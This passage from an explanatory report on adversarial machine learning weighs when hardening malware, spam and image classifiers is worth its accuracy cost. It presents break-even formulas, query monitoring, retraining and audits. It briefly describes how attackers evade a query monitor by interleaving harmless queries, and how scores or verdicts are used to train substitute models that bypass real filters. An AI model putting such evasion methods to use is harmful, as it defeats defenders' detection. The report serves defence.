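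Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their equation implies the opposite, because the permitted loss rises with the ordinary model's accuracy, $A$. An inaccurate model would get many of the adversarial inputs wrong even after hardening.

### The break-even share for a detector

If the defender sets both versions of a detector to the same false alarm rate, only the attacks matter. Suppose hardening loses $\ell$ percentage points of detection on unmodified attacks and gains $g$ points on adversarial ones. If a share $q$ of attacks is adversarial, the hardened detector catches more attacks overall when $qg > (1-q)\ell$, or

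$$q > \frac{\ell}{\ell+g}$$

If hardening a detector lowers its detection rate by 5 percentage points on ordinary attacks and raises it by 50 points on adversarial ones, it breaks even when 9.1% of attacks are adversarial. Out of 1,000 attacks, that would be 91. The hardened detector would catch about 45 more of those and about 45 fewer of the other 909.

The 9.1% is a share of attacks, while $p$ was a share of all inputs. If one input in 1,000 is malicious, 9.1% of attacks is only about one input in 11,000. A defender who confused the two would greatly overestimate how common adversarial inputs have to be for the more robust detector to be worth its cost.

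If a missed adversarial attack does $k$ times as much harm as a missed unmodified one, the break-even share becomes $\ell/(\ell+kg)$. With $k=10$, the share falls from 9.1% to 1%. But ransomware does the same damage whether or not it was disguised, so a high $k$ makes sense only if the attackers who use disguises are also more dangerous.

The answer can depend on the false alarm rate at which the defender compares the detectors. Fleshman and colleagues' constrained version of MalConv and the original both flagged about 9% of harmless files. At that rate, the constrained version detected 8.4 percentage points less of the unmodified malware and more than 80 points more of the padded malware, so the break-even share is about 9%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the earlier bell-curve estimates give a loss of 23 points and a gain of at most 59, so the break-even share is at least 28%.

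The gain from hardening also depends on which attack the defender expects. One of Novo and Morla's hardened traffic detectors did worse than the original against an attack it was not trained on. Hardening would not be justified against that attack, however large the share of adversarial inputs.

Both formulas average over many attacks. If an attacker can keep trying until one attack succeeds, the defender should instead compare how long each detector takes to bypass.

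### When the robustness figure is wrong

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a break-even calculation by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), who compared three image models. The first was undefended. The second used adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which trains a network to give similar outputs for a picture and its adversarial version. The third, M-PGD, used more standard adversarial training. ALP became the best choice once attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. M-PGD was more accurate than ALP on unmodified pictures and more robust than the undefended model, but it was never the best choice, because the undefended model did better whenever attackers were rare enough for M-PGD to beat ALP.

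The 7.1% figure is based on attackers who kept within a perturbation budget and searched for only ten steps. Later in 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked an ALP network with a longer search and reported that it classified only 0.6% of pictures correctly. An undefended model does about as badly, so almost no gain in robustness remained to offset the loss of ordinary accuracy.

Such reversals are common. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later work found less robust than first reported. Hoffman describes a 2020 study that defeated 13 more, even though their designers had tested each one against repeated attacks. Croce and colleagues reduced one model's robust accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 7.4%. If hardening that model had lowered its ordinary accuracy by five percentage points, and an undefended model had misclassified every input under attack, the correction would have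 raised the break-even share from about 9% to 40%.

Even when robustness is measured soundly, the result is less favourable to hardening than Raff and colleagues' formula, because real hardened models make many more errors under attack than on ordinary inputs. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. On unmodified pictures, the ordinary version was 93.1% accurate and the hardened one 82.6%. Under attack, the ordinary version was 2.3% accurate and the hardened one 51.6%. If errors on both kinds of picture do equal harm, the hardened network is the better choice only when at least 17.5% of pictures are adversarial. The formula, which assumes that hardening stops almost all attacks, gives 11.2%.

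### Attackers who respond to the detector

The most doubtful assumption is that the share of attacks that are adversarial stays fixed. Attackers disguise their malware if it helps them, and whether it helps depends on the detector. Suppose the original detector catches 95% of unmodified attacks and 20% of adversarial ones, while the hardened one catches 90% and 70%. The hardened detector again loses 5 percentage points on unmodified attacks and gains 50 on adversarial ones.

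| Adversarial share of attacks | Caught by original | Caught by hardened |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.5% | 89.6% |
| 9.1% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 80.0% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 70.0% |

If a defender sees that 2% of attacks are disguised to evade detection, keeping the original detector catches about four percentage points more attacks than switching to the more robust one. If attackers then discover that disguises work and all start using them, the original detector catches 50 points fewer.

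Not every attacker would switch, because a disguise takes effort. It raises the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 80% against the original detector, but only from 10% to 30% against the hardened one. If a successful attack is worth $V$, a disguise is worth making when it costs less than $0.75V$ against the original or less than $0.20V$ against the hardened one. Attackers whose costs fall between these amounts would use disguises only against the original.

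The adversarial share can therefore differ between the two detectors. Call it $q_0$ for the original and $q_1$ for the hardened one. In percentage points, the hardened detector catches more when

$$90 - 20q_1 > 95 - 75q_0$$

If the shares are equal, the break-even is 9.1%, as before. If hardening makes everyone give up disguises, $q_0$ only needs to exceed 6.7%. A company that already uses a hardened detector might see few adversarial attacks because the detector deters them, and wrongly conclude that it doesn't need the protection.

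Attackers can also respond to a hardened detector by looking for unmodified malware that it misses. Hoffman expects persistent attackers to exploit whatever compromise a defender makes between accuracy and robustness. He adds that an input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task, so attackers can learn from someone else's system. A company may have little warning before its first adversarial attack.

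Raff and colleagues also expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way in if companies improve only their conventional security and their models' ordinary accuracy. They therefore recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans even if it isn't worthwhile today.

The share of attacks that are adversarial can also differ between customers. Hoffman points out that a security vendor that mostly faces opportunistic criminals may tune its product to a wide range of common threats, leaving a government customer exposed to a targeted attack. If adversarial attacks make up 2% of attacks on most customers but 30% of attacks on one ministry, the vendor in the example above should give the ministry a different detector.

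### Evidence on attackers and practitioners

Little is known about how often real attackers use adversarial examples. The 4,600 uncertain phishing pages that NIST describes come from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* by Apruzzese and colleagues (2023). According to Eykholt and colleagues, the attackers used simple tricks such as cropping and did not use any published attack algorithm.

About 2% of those pages were adversarial, but a defender can't assume the same share holds for all attacks, because the sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about. It would exclude any page disguised well enough to make the detector confident that it was harmless. Still, the study suggests that a defender should test against blurring and cropping before making the detector robust to optimised changes.

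Attacks studied in research can also assume knowledge that a real attacker wouldn't have. Eykholt and colleagues examine an attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records, in which a doctor or nurse hides one improper request among others that look normal. Even the version that assumes partial knowledge requires the attacker to know roughly 30% of a week's access log, or some 24,700 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. IT staff could get the whole log, but they might also be able to bypass the software entirely. Robustness to such an attack should therefore count for little in the estimated gain from a more robust detector.

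An absence of reported attacks is weak evidence, however, because few companies look for them. In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, only one had implemented a defence, and none monitored their models for such attacks. One participant believed that an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to create an adversarial example, but the public interface to the company's models would have been enough.

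Some participants in a study by Mink and colleagues would have accepted lower accuracy if the threat were serious enough. Others would not accept any drop in accuracy, especially in finance, where errors directly lose money. The researchers recruited participants through a freelancing site, and most worked on tasks such as sales forecasting rather than detecting attacks, so antivirus companies may be better prepared. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

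### Watching and limiting queries

A defender can often make attacks harder without changing the model or losing accuracy. One option is to monitor queries, because an attacker searching for an adversarial example usually sends many nearly identical inputs in quick succession. Eykholt and colleagues tested Blacklight, a tool that compares each new query with recent ones and raises an alert if two are too similar. They ran 100 trials of each attack on the two CIFAR-10 networks described above, with Blacklight's memory set to 50 queries. To succeed, the attacker had to fool the network before causing an alert.

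| Network | Accuracy on unmodified pictures | Successful attacks with full knowledge of the model | Successful attacks using only the model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no monitoring | 93.1% | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary, monitored | 93.1% | 41 | 24 |
| Hardened, no monitoring | 82.6% | 100 | 100 |
| Hardened, monitored | 82.6% | 7 | 13 |

Monitoring alone stopped 76 of the 100 attacks that used only scores. Hardening the monitored network stopped another 11 but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. Without monitoring, hardening raised the average number of queries these attacks needed from 63 to 72, a difference within the margin of error. An attacker free to submit any picture would need about 14 attempts on average to find an ordinary error in the original network, but only about six in the hardened one.

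These trials probably gave the attacker more freedom than a standard robustness test does. Every unmonitored attack on the hardened network succeeded, yet the network kept 81% accuracy against the same score-based method in a separate test. The figures for attackers with full knowledge also need careful interpretation, because an attacker with a copy of the model could search for a successful attack on it without causing an alert.

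Blacklight raised no false alerts on three test collections, the largest containing 117,577 landmark photographs. But those collections consist of separate pictures and recordings. Real users resend photographs after small edits. Software companies also release new versions of programs that differ only slightly from the old ones, so a malware scanner might see many innocent near-duplicates.

Attackers can adapt by adding harmless queries until the tool discards its record of the suspicious ones. When Eykholt and colleagues had the attacker send 35 harmless queries between suspicious ones, about a quarter of attacks on the hardened network succeeded. With more harmless queries in between, almost all did. Attackers can also spread queries over several accounts, or use ordinary-looking queries to train a substitute model and attack that instead. Monitoring therefore mainly delays attackers,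 which is useful only if someone responds to the alerts.

Raff and colleagues suggest limiting who can query the model, for example by requiring a credit card or a security key. The barrier should be harder to get past than the model. Limiting access suits a paid service better than an email filter, which has to accept messages from strangers.

Defenders should also avoid giving away information. The email security company Proofpoint attached its spam filter's scores to the messages it scanned. Researchers sent many emails, collected the scores, and used them to train a substitute filter, which helped them find messages that would get past the real one. Removing the scores would have made this harder without affecting detection. Raff and colleagues add that the attack did not affect other parts of Proofpoint's detection system.

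### Keeping the model on the company's servers

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. They found robust models most useful after a security breach had exposed a model or its data, and when customers received a copy of the model that an attacker could take apart, as in the Cylance bypass. Governments can obtain copies as easily as researchers can, and Hoffman notes that China's army has bought foreign antivirus products, probably to look for ways around them.

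Running the detector on the company's servers keeps attackers from getting a copy and lets the company change the model without warning. But the detector may not work when a customer is offline, and customers have to send the company their files or data about those files.

Attackers can learn to evade a private model by studying its answers. The antivirus company Kaspersky tested this on its own malware detector, in a setting where users sent a file's features to a cloud service and received a verdict. Its researchers trained a substitute model on the verdicts and used it to create malware that evaded the real detector. Returning only a verdict, and only after a delay, would slow this attack.

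### Frequent retraining

The protection from frequent retraining depends on how quickly attackers can catch up. If a company retrains every $T$ days and an attacker needs $b$ days to build an attack against each new version, a working attack is available for a share

$$\frac{T-b}{T}$$

of the time. An attack that takes ten days to build would be usable 89% of the time with quarterly retraining and 67% of the time with monthly retraining. It would never be ready in time if the company retrained every week.

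Some attacks survive retraining, as Nasr and colleagues found with Magika. Retraining on similar data might preserve the weakness that the attack exploits, such as a strong association between certain text and harmless files. Each update can also cause regressions, which the company has to test for.

### Adding other detectors

Hoffman reports that security vendors generally don't see attacks on their models as a major threat, because they use the models alongside other tools. If a file gets past a model that examines its contents, the vendor may still catch it by running it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and observing what it does. Eykholt and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Facebook, where content reaches the spam classifier only after passing many checks for automated accounts, improper access and other malicious activity.

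More layers reduce the harm from missed attacks, but they don't necessarily change whether hardening is worthwhile. Suppose a second layer catches a share $s_u$ of the unmodified attacks that reach it and a share $s_a$ of the adversarial ones. The break-even share becomes

$$\frac{\ell(1-s_u)}{\ell(1-s_u)+g(1-s_a)}$$

If the second layer catches both kinds of attack equally well, the extra factors cancel and the share stays at 9.1% in the earlier example. If it catches half of the unmodified attacks and 80% of the adversarial ones, the share rises to 20%. A sandbox might have this effect if attackers changed a file's appearance but not its behaviour. Even when the share stays the same, the choice of detector affects fewer attacks, so hardening may no longer justify the cost of training.

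The layers add protection only if they fail on different inputs. Hoffman warns that models trained separately may learn the same misleading clues, and he expects more protection from models that use different kinds of data.

Sometimes the best change is to stop relying on the classifier. Starting in 2018, fraudsters in China used photographs and deepfake software to get past a tax system's facial recognition and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the tax office could have required people to register in person and given them a cryptographic key to prove their identity. That would have been easier than making the face classifier more robust.

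### Estimating the adversarial share by audit

The break-even share is useful only if the defender has some idea of the actual share. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts check a random sample of the model's decisions, which puts a ceiling on how common attacks can be. If none of $n$ randomly chosen inputs turns out to be adversarial, the defender can be 95% confident that the true share is below about

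$$\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that fewer than 1% of inputs are adversarial, the experts would have to check about 300 and find none.

To rule out an adversarial share of 9.1% among attacks on a detector, a defender needs a sample that contains 32 attacks, none of them adversarial. If one input in 1,000 is malicious, finding 32 attacks means checking about 32,000 inputs. Checking only the inputs the detector flagged would be faster but misleading, because it would miss the adversarial attacks that got past the detector. A defender can reduce the work by checking more of the inputs that another tool marked as suspicious, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

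An audit shows only what attackers have done so far. As the earlier example shows, they can change tactics quickly once they learn that a disguise works, so a low share now may not stay low for as long as the detector is in use.

### Advice for governments and exposed organisations

Hoffman wrote his report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He makes four recommendations to the US government:

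- Build security into the design of machine-learning systems, including ways to detect and block people who are probing them.
- Encourage diverse and redundant defences, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable where a model might fail.
- Find and protect shared dependencies. Many antivirus companies use samples from VirusTotal, for example, so corrupted samples there could mislead several products at once.
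- Stop rival states from stealing training data or sabotaging models during development.

Raff and colleagues generally advise against robust models, but they make an exception for organisations that offer attackers a high reward, supply models to others, or work in or for government. They suggest that these organisations list the models they use and the plausible attacks on each, harden the models at highest risk, and reduce the remaining risk by changing the processes around the models. The exception would cover many security companies, since their customers depend on their models.

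### Privacy of the training data

Hardening may also reveal more about the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in that data. This matters more for a filter trained on private emails than for one trained on public malware. Song and colleagues (2019) found that robust training made such leaks worse, but Croce and colleagues got mixed results across many robust image models, some of which leaked less than an ordinary model. Leakage had no strong relationship with robust accuracy and depended mostly on the generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on training data and on new data. If half the records were in the training data, an attacker who guesses that a record was included whenever the model classifies it correctly will be right $50 + \text{gap}/2$ percent of the time. A gap of 15 points gives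 57.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A defender with sensitive training data should measure this gap for both the ordinary and the robust detector, including on adversarial inputs, since robust models can fit their training data much better than new data.

### A procedure for the defender

1. **Describe the attackers.** Write down what they can change, whether they can retry, what they know about the detector and how much harm a successful attack would do. Do this separately for customers who face different threats.
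2. **Reduce the attackers' opportunities.** Hide unnecessary scores, limit and monitor queries, and keep the model on the company's servers where possible. Add a detector that uses different evidence. These steps come before any decision about hardening because they change how much it can gain.
3. **Choose a tolerable false alarm rate.** Base it on how many alarms people can review or how many harmless inputs the service can afford to block. Set the original and hardened detectors to this rate using data that played no part in training or testing them.
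4. **Measure the loss and the gain.** Test both versions on recent unmodified attacks and on realistic adversarial ones, including simple tricks and attacks that were not part of the training. Search for longer than the training attack did. If the results differ between attacks, use the smallest gain that a likely attacker could force.
5. **Calculate the break-even share.** Adjust it if missed adversarial attacks do more harm than other missed attacks. If attackers can retry, compare the time to bypass as well.
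6. **Estimate the actual share.** Audit inputs that the detector let through as well as those it flagged. Then estimate how far the share would rise if attackers learned the original detector's weakness.
7. **Choose a detector.** Keep the original if even the higher estimate is below the break-even share. Replace it if the current share is already above. If the break-even share lies between the two estimates, try running both detectors together at the same combined false alarm rate, as Incer and colleagues did, and see how many attacks of each kind the pair catches.
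8. **Check the new version before release and repeat the audit afterwards.** Look for attacks that the old version caught and the new one misses. Recalculate when the threat changes, and keep the original detector available in case the hardened one does worse in practice.
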